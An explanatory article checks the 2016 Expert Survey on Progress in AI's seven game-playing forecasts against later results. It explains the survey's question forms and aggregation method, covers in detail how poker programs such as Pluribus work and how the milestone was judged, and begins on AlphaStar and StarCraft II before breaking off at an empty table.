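# How the 2016 AI expert survey's game-playing forecasts resolved

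## What the 2016 survey asked about games and how to read its dates

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was an online questionnaire in which machine learning researchers forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) would gain various abilities. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Its best-known questions were about when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and composing a hit song. Seven of the 32 are about playing games. The survey's ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, so most of the game forecasts can now be compared with what AI systems have done.

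Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to every researcher who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted (21%) replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. To avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong opinions, the team left the survey's subject out of the invitation and kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes. They also compared respondents with a random sample of the researchers who had not replied. Respondents had spent somewhat less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but the team judged the differences small. The game questions concern what the best resourced labs could do, but 82% of respondents worked in universities, so many were guessing about the capacity of organisations they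 did not work for.

Each of the survey's 352 experts was asked about four milestones chosen at random from 32, so each game question has only a few dozen answers, from 24 for StarCraft II to 44 for playing an unfamiliar computer game. Attributing any single game forecast to all 352 experts is therefore misleading.

### The seven game milestones

Games were prominent in AI research in the spring of 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March, two months before the survey opened. A year earlier, DeepMind researchers had published the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Both systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives a reward such as a game score, and adjusts itself to make the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. AlphaGo also learned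 from games against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, gives a program an opponent of roughly its own strength at every stage and as many games as the computers can run.

These methods need a great deal of play, and the survey questions included figures on how much. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to one. The deep Q-network beat professional game testers on 47% of its Atari games, but after hundreds of hours of practice. Sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of play, was the obvious weakness of game-playing AI in 2016.

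Three of the seven game-playing milestones limit how much a program can practice. The Go milestone requires a program to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. It is easy to misread because a program had already beaten one of the world's best players. Another milestone allows twenty minutes of practice on each Atari game, and a third allows less than ten minutes on a computer game picked at random. The remaining four (poker, StarCraft II, Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games) set a standard of play but no limit on practice. An eighth question was about when a machine could explain its moves in a game to a layman, but it does not belong with the seven because it concerns explanation rather than play.

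Several of the milestones include conditions that are easy to miss. The StarCraft II program has to work from a video of the screen, and the Angry Birds program has to win on levels it has not seen before. Both Atari milestones exclude "game-specific knowledge", so the designers may not build in facts about a particular game. The milestone on an unfamiliar game is more lenient because the system may train on other games beforehand, but stricter because the randomly chosen game may be difficult.

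For all 32 milestones, the team asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best resourced labs could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. The team told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition is sensible in a forecast of technical progress because it separates what AI can do from what companies find worth doing, but it also makes the forecasts hard to grade.

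The team asked the question in two forms, and each respondent received only one. In the fixed-probabilities form, people gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives 20.) In the table below, the figures for the two forms are medians from the survey's results page, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last column comes from the paper by Grace and her co-authors, who combined both forms into a single date.

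| Milestone | Main conditions | Answers | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance (fixed-probabilities medians) | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years (fixed-years medians) | Years until a 50% chance (aggregate date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best human players | 39 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90% / 95% / 99.5% | 3 (mid-2019) |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 70% / 90% / 99% | 3.6 (start of 2020) |
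| StarCraft II | Beat the best human players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 24 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70% / 90% / 99% | 6 (mid-2022) |
| Atari in twenty minutes | Outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training play, with no game-specific knowledge | 33 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40% / 75% / 95% | 6.6 (start of 2023) |
| All Atari games | Outperform professional game testers on every game, with no game-specific knowledge | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 60% / 92.5% | 8.8 (early 2025) |
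| Unfamiliar computer game | Match a human novice at a randomly selected game after less than 10 minutes of play; training on other games allowed | 44 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25% / 50% / 80% | 12.4 (late 2028) |
| Go | Defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | 42 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10% / 25% / 60% | 17.6 (start of 2034) |

The calendar dates count from the end of May 2016, roughly the middle of the survey period. Grace (2017) noted that respondents rated Angry Birds the easiest of all 32 milestones, with a 90% chance of success within six years under one form of the question and within ten years under the other.

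### Why the two question forms disagree

A consistent forecaster who says a milestone will reach a 50% chance in ten years would also, if asked for its chance within ten years, say 50%. For the full set of Atari games, the median answers to the two forms match at that point but differ later. The fixed-probabilities respondents, who named years, reached 90% at 15 years, while the fixed-years respondents, who named probabilities, were only at 60% by year 20. For the other six games, the fixed-years answers imply later dates throughout. The fixed-probabilities respondents put StarCraft II at 90% within a decade, and the fixed-years respondents put it at 70%. For Atari in twenty minutes, the figures were 90% and 40%.

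Grace and her co-authors found an effect of question form in every forecasting question they asked, including those on human-level AI. Levermore (2023), a blog post that grades the survey, disputes that the effect always goes in the same direction. He compared forecasts for ten milestones at the ten-year point and found that the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for five, identical ones for three and earlier ones for two. Since different people answered each form, some of the mismatch could be chance. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, reports that the two forms of the question on all Atari games got 19 and 20 answers. She thinks a mismatch on one question is no great cause for alarm with so few people, but finds the same mismatch across many questions highly suspicious. The StarCraft II question got 24 answers in total, so the median for each form probably comes from about a dozen people,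 and one or two different respondents could have moved it by years.

The disagreement between the two question forms affects how many milestones the respondents appear to have expected by now. The ten-year chances in the fixed-years column add up to 3.55, so a forecaster who held those medians would have expected three or four of the seven game milestones to be feasible by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities medians imply a little over five. The same gap appears across the whole survey, where Grace counted 16 of the 32 milestones as more likely than not within ten years under one form and 28 under the other. The paper's combined method gives 20.

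Nobody has established which form produces better forecasts. In 2016, the survey team found no clear guidance in the psychological literature. Two survey rounds later, in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues still did not know, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave the two forms equal weight.

### How the survey paper arrives at one date

Most readers of the paper will have seen the aggregate date in the last column. This is the year in which an averaged curve reaches 50%, but the paper labels it a median, which readers could mistake for the middle answer of the group. The team computed the date in three steps.

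Each respondent had supplied three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Through these points the team drew a smooth curve, F(t), for the chance that the milestone is feasible within t years. They used a gamma curve, which starts at zero, climbs towards 100%, and has two adjustable numbers that control how soon and how gradually it climbs. For each respondent they chose the two numbers that made the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. Next they averaged the curves. With n respondents, the combined chance at year t is

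F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The aggregate date is the t at which F̄(t) equals 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but generally misses a third. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) tested how much this matters, using answers from the 2023 round of the survey. Some individual fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% for that year. In such cases the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point, and the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with curves that match all three points. The averaging method had a larger effect. Taking the median of the respondents' curves at each year, instead of the mean as the team did, would have lowered early probabilities and raised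 late ones. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. His tests covered jobs and human-level AI, so they don't measure the effect on the game milestones.

For those milestones the curve's shape may matter more than his results suggest, because the earliest date on the fixed-years form is ten years. If someone gave Angry Birds a 90% chance within ten years, we can't tell whether they expected success in year two or year nine, so the gamma formula determines the earlier probabilities. The simplest gamma curve that reaches 90% at year ten passes 50% at year three. This is probably why the aggregate date for Angry Birds, 3 years, is earlier than the 4 years people gave when asked directly for a 50% date. The "all Atari games" milestone shows the same reversal, with an aggregate of 8.8 years and a direct answer of 10. For the other five milestones the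 aggregate is later than the fixed-probabilities median, as expected when the more cautious fixed-years group is included.

### Go as a worked example

The choice of figure matters most for Go. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance at 8.5 years, around the end of 2024. The aggregate forecast reaches 50% at 17.6 years, at the start of 2034. Respondents who named probabilities gave a 10% chance by mid-2026 and 25% by mid-2036. They gave no 50% date, but a straight line between their 20-year and 50-year answers crosses 50% after about 41 years, near 2057.

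If a lab first meets the Go wording in 2029, the respondents will have been more than four years too optimistic by the fixed-probabilities median, but about five years too pessimistic by the aggregate date. The fixed-years group would look even more pessimistic, because they gave the milestone at most a one in four chance before 2036. If no system has met the wording by December 2026, the milestone will be two years late by the fixed-probabilities median, but the aggregate date will still be seven years away. The fixed-years group would then look well calibrated, because they thought it 90% likely that the milestone would not be feasible by mid-2026.

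The aggregate date for Go describes hardly anyone's view. Straight-line interpolation between the medians gives about an 83% chance of reaching the milestone within 17.6 years for the fixed-probabilities group and about 21% for the fixed-years group. These average to 52%, close to the 50% that defines the aggregate date. The seemingly moderate forecast for the 2030s is therefore a midpoint between one group that expected success by then and another that did not. The same applies to the unfamiliar computer game, where 69% and 31% average to 50% at 12.4 years.

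People who grade the survey have mostly used the fixed-probabilities medians. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the survey's accuracy, lists Go at 2024.5, which is 8.5 years added to the start of 2016. Levermore used the same medians in early 2023, explaining that none of the dates in the fixed-years form had arrived. The ten-year date has now passed, and the ten-year column is the clearest basis for a verdict in late 2026 because it is the only one in which respondents gave a probability for a past date that was the same for everyone in their group.

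The choice of figures matters less for the easier milestones. For poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft II and Atari in twenty minutes, the fixed-probabilities median and the aggregate date differ by at most 1.6 years, and all of these dates had passed by early 2023. The choice still matters for Atari in twenty minutes, because the fixed-years group gave it only a 40% chance by mid-2026. If AI had not achieved it by then, that would count as a miss under the other two sets of figures but as the more likely outcome under the fixed-years figures.

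A person who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2024 also gives it a 50% chance of happening later or not at all, so one missed 50% date is weak evidence about their skill. The 90% dates are more informative. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median forecasts were a 90% chance of feasibility before the end of 2021 for poker, by mid-2022 for Angry Birds, and by mid-2026 for both StarCraft II and Atari in twenty minutes. The typical respondent in that group therefore thought each milestone had only a 10% chance of missing its date.

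### What counts as reaching a milestone

Judging whether a forecast was early or late requires deciding when the milestone became feasible, which is hard under the survey's definition. If a lab builds a system that meets the wording, the task is feasible. If no lab is known to have built one, the task may be beyond current methods, no well-funded team may have tried, or a lab may have done it privately. As Levermore puts it, "'has happened' implies 'feasible', but 'feasible' does not imply 'has happened'". The problem is worse for games than for tasks such as translation. A company can sell a good translator whether or not it wins prestige, but a lab that has already won attention with one game has little commercial reason to go back and satisfy the remaining conditions of a survey question.

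Graders have dealt with this in two ways. On a strict reading, a milestone counts only if a public system has met every condition in its wording. Levermore scores this way and accepts that it probably undercounts what labs can do. On a lenient reading, a milestone counts if published results make it likely that a leading lab could have met the wording within a year. Grace applied this reading to Atari in 2020. She asked whether the lab "did or could" meet each condition, and judged how likely that was rather than answering yes or no.

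The strict and lenient readings would treat differently a program that beats the best StarCraft II players but reads the positions of units directly from the game's software. It fails the strict reading because the wording requires a video of the screen. On the lenient reading, the grader has to estimate how hard it would be to add video input. If other programs already extract that kind of information from video reliably, a year looks like ample time for a rich lab. If no program can do so at the speed of a professional match, video input could be the hardest part of the task, and beating the best players without it would show little about whether a lab could add it.

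Under the strict reading, two graders with the same evidence should usually agree. But that reading measures labs' interests along with their abilities, and the survey team told respondents to ignore those interests. The lenient reading is closer to the question as asked, but it depends on a guess about a project that never took place, and a generous grader could find almost anything feasible. The best check on such generosity is a serious attempt that failed, because a well-funded team's failure after more than a year of work is real evidence that the task was not feasible when they began. A lack of reported attempts by the large labs is much weaker evidence, as are disappointing results from hobbyists or small university groups.

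The one-year allowance also shifts the dates, because a task that is feasible in mid-2026 may take a lab until mid-2027 to complete. Levermore allowed for this in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, by testing only the forecasts for the first five and a half years. A system unveiled in the spring of 2027 after less than a year of work could still show that a milestone was feasible at the survey's ten-year mark. In December 2026, a strict "no" on a forecast for mid-2026 is therefore provisional for a few more months. For forecasts that fell due in 2019 or 2021, the extra year has already passed.

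## Poker: matches against professionals and the World Series wording

The survey's poker milestone was "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." Respondents who named years gave it a 50% chance of being reached by mid-2019, and the aggregate date is the start of 2020. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, and graders have since counted the milestone as reached that year. But the World Series consists of tournaments and Pluribus's matches were not tournaments, so whether the graders are right depends on how much those matches show about tournament play.

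### Why hidden cards make poker hard

The leading programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Over four rounds of betting, players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise by up to all their chips. If more than one player remains at the end, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

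In chess or Go, both players see the whole position, so a program can look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of each position it might reach, and choose the best. A poker player has to judge which cards the opponents probably hold, using their bets as clues. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepStack* that this reasoning is circular, because what a bet reveals depends on what the opponent believes about the first player's cards, and that belief depends on the first player's own bets. The two-player game is also difficult because of its size, with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points compared with Go's 10¹⁷⁰.

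The value of an action in poker also depends on how often a player takes it. A player who bets only with the best possible hand earns little because opponents learn to fold, and one who always bluffs loses because opponents learn to call. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary lookahead fails here. Suppose a program secretly chooses first and assumes its opponent will play each move a third of the time. Every move then has an average value of zero, so the program may as well always play rock, but an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every round.

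A program needs a balanced strategy that opponents can't exploit. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the players take turns in the better seat, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players.

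### How the programs learn and play

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the three programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em between 2016 and 2019, all use some form of counterfactual regret minimisation. This is a way of approaching an equilibrium by repeatedly playing or solving a game against oneself. For each available action *a*, the program keeps a running total, its regret:

new regret(*a*) = old regret(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − *v̄*

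Here *v*(*a*) is what the action would have earned in the latest game, and *v̄* is the average of these values over all actions, weighted by how likely the program was to take each. In the basic version, the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if none is positive.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to follow by hand. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Two copies, A and B, start by choosing at random and take turns updating their regrets.

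| Game | Copy that updates | Other copy's move | Value of rock / paper / scissors | Average value *v̄* | Regrets for rock / paper / scissors | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Paper | −1 / 0 / 1 | 0 | −1 / 0 / 1 | Always scissors |
| 2 | B | Scissors | 1 / −1 / 0 | 0 | 1 / −1 / 0 | Always rock |
| 3 | A | Rock | 0 / 1 / −1 | −1 | 0 / 2 / 1 | Paper two-thirds of the time, scissors one-third |

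In game 3, copy A does badly by always playing scissors and switches to a mixture of moves. The strategies keep swinging back and forth after that, but each copy's average strategy over all the games approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move one-third of the time.

In poker, the program keeps separate regrets for every decision point, which is a particular combination of private cards, shared cards and earlier bets. After a simulated hand, it goes back through one player's decisions and calculates what the other actions would have earned. This calculation is the "counterfactual" part, and the program can do it because it has the strategy of every copy at the table.

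No computer could store regrets for 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so Libratus and Pluribus first solve a simplified game. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus treats a bet of $101 like a bet of $100 and groups similar hands. On the last betting round, for example, it reduces 2.4 billion card combinations to 1.25 million groups. The solution to the simplified game is a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint.

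A blueprint alone was not enough to beat professionals. In 2015 a program called Claudico, which relied on this kind of simplification, lost clearly to a team of them. Its successors therefore also search during play, working out a finer strategy for the situation at hand:

- DeepStack has no blueprint. It solves the position afresh at each decision, looks a limited distance ahead, and uses neural networks to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond that point. Its developers trained the networks on millions of random poker situations that they had already solved.
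- Libratus follows its blueprint early in a hand, then solves the rest of the hand in detail, usually from the third betting round. It also adds to the blueprint between sessions of play, using its opponents' actual bets to decide which gaps to fill first.
- Pluribus usually can't search to the end of a hand early on, because extra players multiply the possibilities. It looks a short way ahead and assumes that each player will then continue in one of four ways: by the blueprint, or by a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan, like always playing rock, does badly in this search because the simulated opponents can switch to the reply that beats it.

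Before it acts, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because otherwise its bets would reveal its cards.

### The matches

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. In the two-player game, professionals regard 50 mbb as a sizeable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb.

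DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries one-on-one in November and December 2016. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars to the top three. Only 11 players finished, but together the professionals played 44,852 hands. DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220.

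The margin is so wide because luck dominates short matches. To narrow it, the team used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result was luck and removes it. Suppose the program's position is worth 20 chips on average across all the shared cards that could come next, and the card that comes makes it worth 300 on average. AIVAT subtracts the 280-chip difference. It makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices, but not for the humans', because nobody knows the probabilities behind those. The corrections average out to zero in the long run, so they favour neither side, even where the estimates of value are poor.

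After this adjustment, DeepStack's win rate was 486 mbb, with a margin of error of 40. The adjustment moved Martin Sturc, the best-placed human, from 515 mbb ahead of DeepStack to 70 behind. That gap was within the margin of error of 119, so neither side clearly won his match. DeepStack beat the other ten players who finished their matches by statistically significant margins.

The opponents may have been weak. The team accepted self-described professional poker players, and two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb, which is more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

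Libratus faced stronger opponents in January 2017, when it beat four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands, with a prize pool of $200,000. Within eight months of the survey, Libratus and DeepStack had both beaten professionals at the two-player game, but the World Series Main Event is played with many players at a table.

Pluribus closed much of that gap. In the first of two experiments, it played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles. Ferguson won the World Series Main Event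 in 2000.

Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand in the first experiment, with a standard error of 25, and 32 in the second, with a standard error of 15. Statistically, these results are much weaker than DeepStack's. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was ahead. They found that if it had no real advantage, the chance of a result at least this good was 2.8% in the first experiment and 1.4% in the second. The two-sided 95% interval for the first experiment runs from just below zero to about 97 mbb. If we combine the two experiments, the chance that luck alone would put Pluribus this far ahead is roughly 1 in 500. That is good evidence that it was the better player, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

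Computing power was no obstacle for the "best resourced labs" of the survey question, or for much poorer ones. Solving the training situations for DeepStack's main network took more than 175 years of processor-core time on a cluster of 6,144 cores. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 at 2019 cloud rates. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors.

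### What a match against professionals can show

A match can show that a program wins money against particular people under particular rules, but even that takes a great many hands. Claudico lost its 80,000-hand match by 91 mbb, nearly twice what professionals consider a sizeable margin, yet Moravčík and colleagues note that 80,000 hands may still be too few to separate the two sides statistically. Pluribus's experiments of 10,000 hands each were informative only because AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, making each experiment equivalent to about 90,000 ordinary hands.

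Results for individual players are even weaker evidence. Ferguson lost to Pluribus by 25 mbb with a standard error of 20, so his match doesn't establish that Pluribus plays better than he does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, list results for the 13 professionals under aliases and warn against drawing conclusions about any of them. The professional who played the most hands (9,121) finished 142 mbb ahead, with a standard error of 86.

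A win also doesn't prove that a program lacks serious weaknesses, because its opponents may not have found them. Slumbot and Act1, two programs from the 2016 computer poker championship, were almost level when they played each other. Yet a technique that searches for weaknesses, with full access to a program's strategy, found Slumbot about 1,300 mbb easier to exploit than Act1. The same technique found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by at least 350 mbb. This suggests that DeepStack is hard to exploit, but the technique is simple, and a cleverer one might have found a weakness.

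The Pluribus experiment gave professionals a reasonable chance to find flaws. They knew which player was Pluribus, it never adapted its strategy to theirs, and they had 12 days. But each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, which is little incentive for people who had won millions.

### Does beating professionals mean being able to win the World Series?

In April 2020, Grace was unsure whether Pluribus had met the survey's wording. The World Series includes several kinds of poker, such as Omaha and seven-card stud, and she didn't know whether these would be harder for a program than hold'em.

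This is probably the least serious of the difficulties. As commenters on Grace's post pointed out, "winning the World Series" ordinarily means winning the Main Event, which is no-limit hold'em. One commenter who had played all three games thought stud and Omaha would not be major obstacles. Stud's fixed bet sizes make it simpler, and Omaha has the same sequence of play as hold'em, with more cards but tighter limits on bets.

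Table size is a more substantial difference. Pluribus played at tables of six, while most Main Event play is at tables of nine or ten. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of players. But most players fold at their first decision, so usually only a few remain in the later rounds, when Pluribus relies most on search. Nine-player hold'em would need a larger blueprint, but Pluribus's took so little computing power to produce that a large lab could use thousands of times as much.

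Changing stack sizes matter more. In Pluribus's matches, every player began every hand with 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm had a good reason for this, since it let them treat each hand as a separate statistical sample. In a tournament, players keep what they win and leave when they run out of chips. One player may have ten times as many chips as another, and the right play with five big blinds is very different from the right play with 200. None of the three programs was tested on this. DeepStack played with 200 big blinds and Pluribus with 100, which is some indirect evidence that the methods would carry over. A lab could also compute separate blueprints for different stack sizes, and a hundred of them would cost about $14,400 at Pluribus's prices.

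Tournament prizes are a further complication, but the survey's wording mostly avoids it because the milestone is only about winning. The 2025 Main Event paid 1,461 of its 9,735 entrants, according to the poker site Pokerology (2025). First prize was $10 million and second prize $6 million (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *WSOP Main Event officially 3rd-largest in history*, 2025). Someone playing for money will therefore sometimes turn down a profitable gamble to survive into the next prize bracket. Among equally skilled players, a player's chance of winning all the chips equals their share of them, so trying to win as many chips as possible on each hand is nearly the right aim for a program. A much better player should be somewhat more careful, because going out early loses the advantage they would have had in later hands.

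### How often would the best player win?

Luck is the main reason the wording is hard to apply. Card Player's list of the largest Main Events gives 8,569 entries for 2019. To win, a player has to turn one starting stack into 8,569 of them, which means doubling it about 13 times. As a rough model, suppose that a player has the same chance of success at each doubling and is out after one failure:

| Chance of success at each doubling | Chance of winning the tournament |
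|---|---|
| 50% (an average entrant) | 1 in 8,569 |
| 60% | about 1 in 790 |
| 70% | about 1 in 106 |

The model gives only a rough estimate, because real stacks don't grow by exact doublings. In it, a player with a 60% chance at each doubling is more than ten times as likely to win as an average entrant, but would still have to enter about 550 Main Events to have an even chance of winning at least one.

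"Well enough to win" therefore can't mean that the program would probably win, because no human plays that well. It can't sensibly mean that the program might win either, because thousands of ordinary entrants meet that standard every year. One commenter on Grace's post thought he would win the World Series a small percentage of the time but would have almost no chance in the kind of match researchers use to test poker programs. Those matches are long and remove luck, which makes them a much harder test in this respect than the tournament.

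The most reasonable interpretation of the World Series wording is that the program must play as well as the strongest entrants, so that it has at least as good a chance of winning. Matches against professionals are relevant evidence of that, while a single tournament would provide very little. If Pluribus had entered the 2019 Main Event, neither winning nor going out on the first day should have changed anyone's mind about its ability.

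### The objection about weak players

Even on this interpretation, beating professionals may not be enough. The Main Event is open to anyone who pays the $10,000 entry fee, so a strong player's results depend heavily on how much they win from weak ones. Another commenter on Grace's post argued that poker programs are poor at this. If someone at the table plays 95% of their hands, a professional will notice and change strategy to profit from it, but a program will keep playing the same way. Brown and Sandholm confirm that Pluribus doesn't adapt its strategy to its opponents. It could therefore beat professionals when it plays them directly, but win fewer chips than they would from a table of amateurs.

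In poker, a balanced strategy profits from opponents' mistakes even though it doesn't adjust to exploit them, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average. A poker player who calls with hopeless hands, for example, loses money to a balanced opponent. DeepStack didn't adapt to individual players, but its estimated winnings ranged from 70 mbb against the best finisher to 1,009 mbb against the worst.

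A player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit an opponent also becomes exploitable. Brown and Sandholm report that in large games, existing techniques for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with humans. Tournament players often have little time to study one another, since they change tables and opponents drop out. But someone who plays 95% of their hands is easy to spot within an hour, and a good professional would surely take advantage.

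These replies make it likely that Pluribus would have done well against amateurs, but they don't show that it would have done better than a professional in the same seat. To test that, researchers would have to have programs and professionals separately play the same weak players, then compare their winnings. Neither Pluribus experiment did this, which is the best remaining reason to doubt the 2019 date.

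### Why graders accept 2019

Graders have counted the poker milestone as met despite these doubts. Alexander writes that all three of his judges accepted Pluribus as meeting it, and he lists it as forecast for 2019 and achieved that year. Levermore also marks poker as achieved in his post for Rethink Priorities, even on his strict reading. That makes sense only if he took the wording to describe a standard of play and not a tournament result.

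Pluribus falls short on a strict reading that requires tournament conditions, since it never played at full tables or with changing stacks. On the lenient reading, it is enough that a leading lab could have filled those gaps within a year, and one very probably could have. The methods already worked in the Main Event's form of poker, the computing was cheap, and the remaining work was mostly to extend them to more players and more stack sizes. The team didn't do that work, but this is weak evidence that it was difficult. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown called Pluribus poker's "final milestone" and said that he and his colleagues would now "close the books on poker". They also kept the code private because people play poker for money, so outsiders couldn't try the program in a tournament format.

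The forecast looks accurate on this reading. Brown and Sandholm submitted their paper on 31 May 2019, almost exactly three years after the middle of the survey period, and the fixed-probabilities median was three years. But the survey allowed a year for development, so if a well-funded team could have started in mid-2018 and produced something like Pluribus by mid-2019, the task was already feasible in 2018. The median would then be up to a year late, and the aggregate date up to a year and a half late. Either way, the respondents were close, and closer than the researchers who answered the same question in 2022 and put the milestone in 2027.

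## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's matches and the screen-video condition

The StarCraft II milestone was to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". Respondents who named years gave it an even chance by mid-2021, and the aggregate date is mid-2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018, well before either date, and in 2019 it reached the top league of the game's online ladder. But it didn't play from a video, and the evidence that it could match the very best players is weak. Pluribus's developers could have met the missing poker conditions with little extra work, but it is much harder to say how far AlphaStar was from meeting the StarCraft II wording.

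### A condition that readers could miss

Survey respondents saw the full wording, which AI Impacts prints on its results page, but readers of the paper may not have. In the first version, from May 2017, Grace and colleagues' description stops at "at least 50" and runs straight into an account of the game, probably because of a percent sign. LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning researchers use, ignores everything after a percent sign on a line unless a backslash precedes it. Anyone who relied on that version would have thought the milestone was only about beating the best players.

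Alexander also omits the condition, listing the task simply as beating the best human StarCraft players. He dates the forecast to 2020, apparently by mistake, since he puts other milestones with the same five-year median in 2021.

The condition limits what the program receives during a game. A person has to work out from moving images where the units are and how badly damaged they are, while a program can get the same facts from the game's software as numbers. Levermore took the wording to allow any kind of training, as long as the program receives only the video when it plays. That seems right, because the Go milestone and one of the Atari milestones include limits on training and this one doesn't.

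### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

In a standard match, two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each sees only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is planning. They also see only one screenful of the map at a time, through a movable view called the camera. Both players act at the same time, and a game of about ten minutes involves thousands of commands. Players choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), and most professionals specialise in one.

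In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Trial and error alone works badly with so many choices. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units and then tries building aircraft. It will use them clumsily at first and lose more often, so training will discourage building aircraft before the program has learned to use them well.

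DeepMind therefore first trained a neural network to imitate people by predicting each action they took in a public collection of recorded games. The resulting agent was already better than 84% of ranked human players. DeepMind then improved it through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In a smaller test, an agent trained without human data scored 149 on DeepMind's internal rating scale, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An agent trained with all the human data scored 1,540.

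Plain self-play can cycle in StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent may forget how to beat an earlier one. In the team's tests, agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong as those trained by a mixture of methods, but they won only 46% of games on average against the earlier version that gave them the most trouble, compared with about 70% for the alternatives.

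The remedy was to train a league of agents with different roles. Three main agents, one per race, trained against themselves and every agent that had ever been in the league, playing more often against those that usually beat them. Another three agents played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and six more looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. These nine "exploiters" were useful if they found a trick that worked, even if they weren't good all-round players, because the main agents then had to learn to stop it.

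The 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips, which comes to about 46 chip-years for all 12. An earlier version, which played the first matches, had trained for 14 days with 16 chips per agent. Its agents had each played up to 200 years of StarCraft II, or about 10 million games.

### The matches

DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016. On 3 November 2018, an audience member asked whether people could play against the program that day, and Oriol Vinyals answered that it was still a bit early in the research. Less than six weeks later, AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0, according to the AI Impacts timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019).

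| Date | Opponent | What AlphaStar could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
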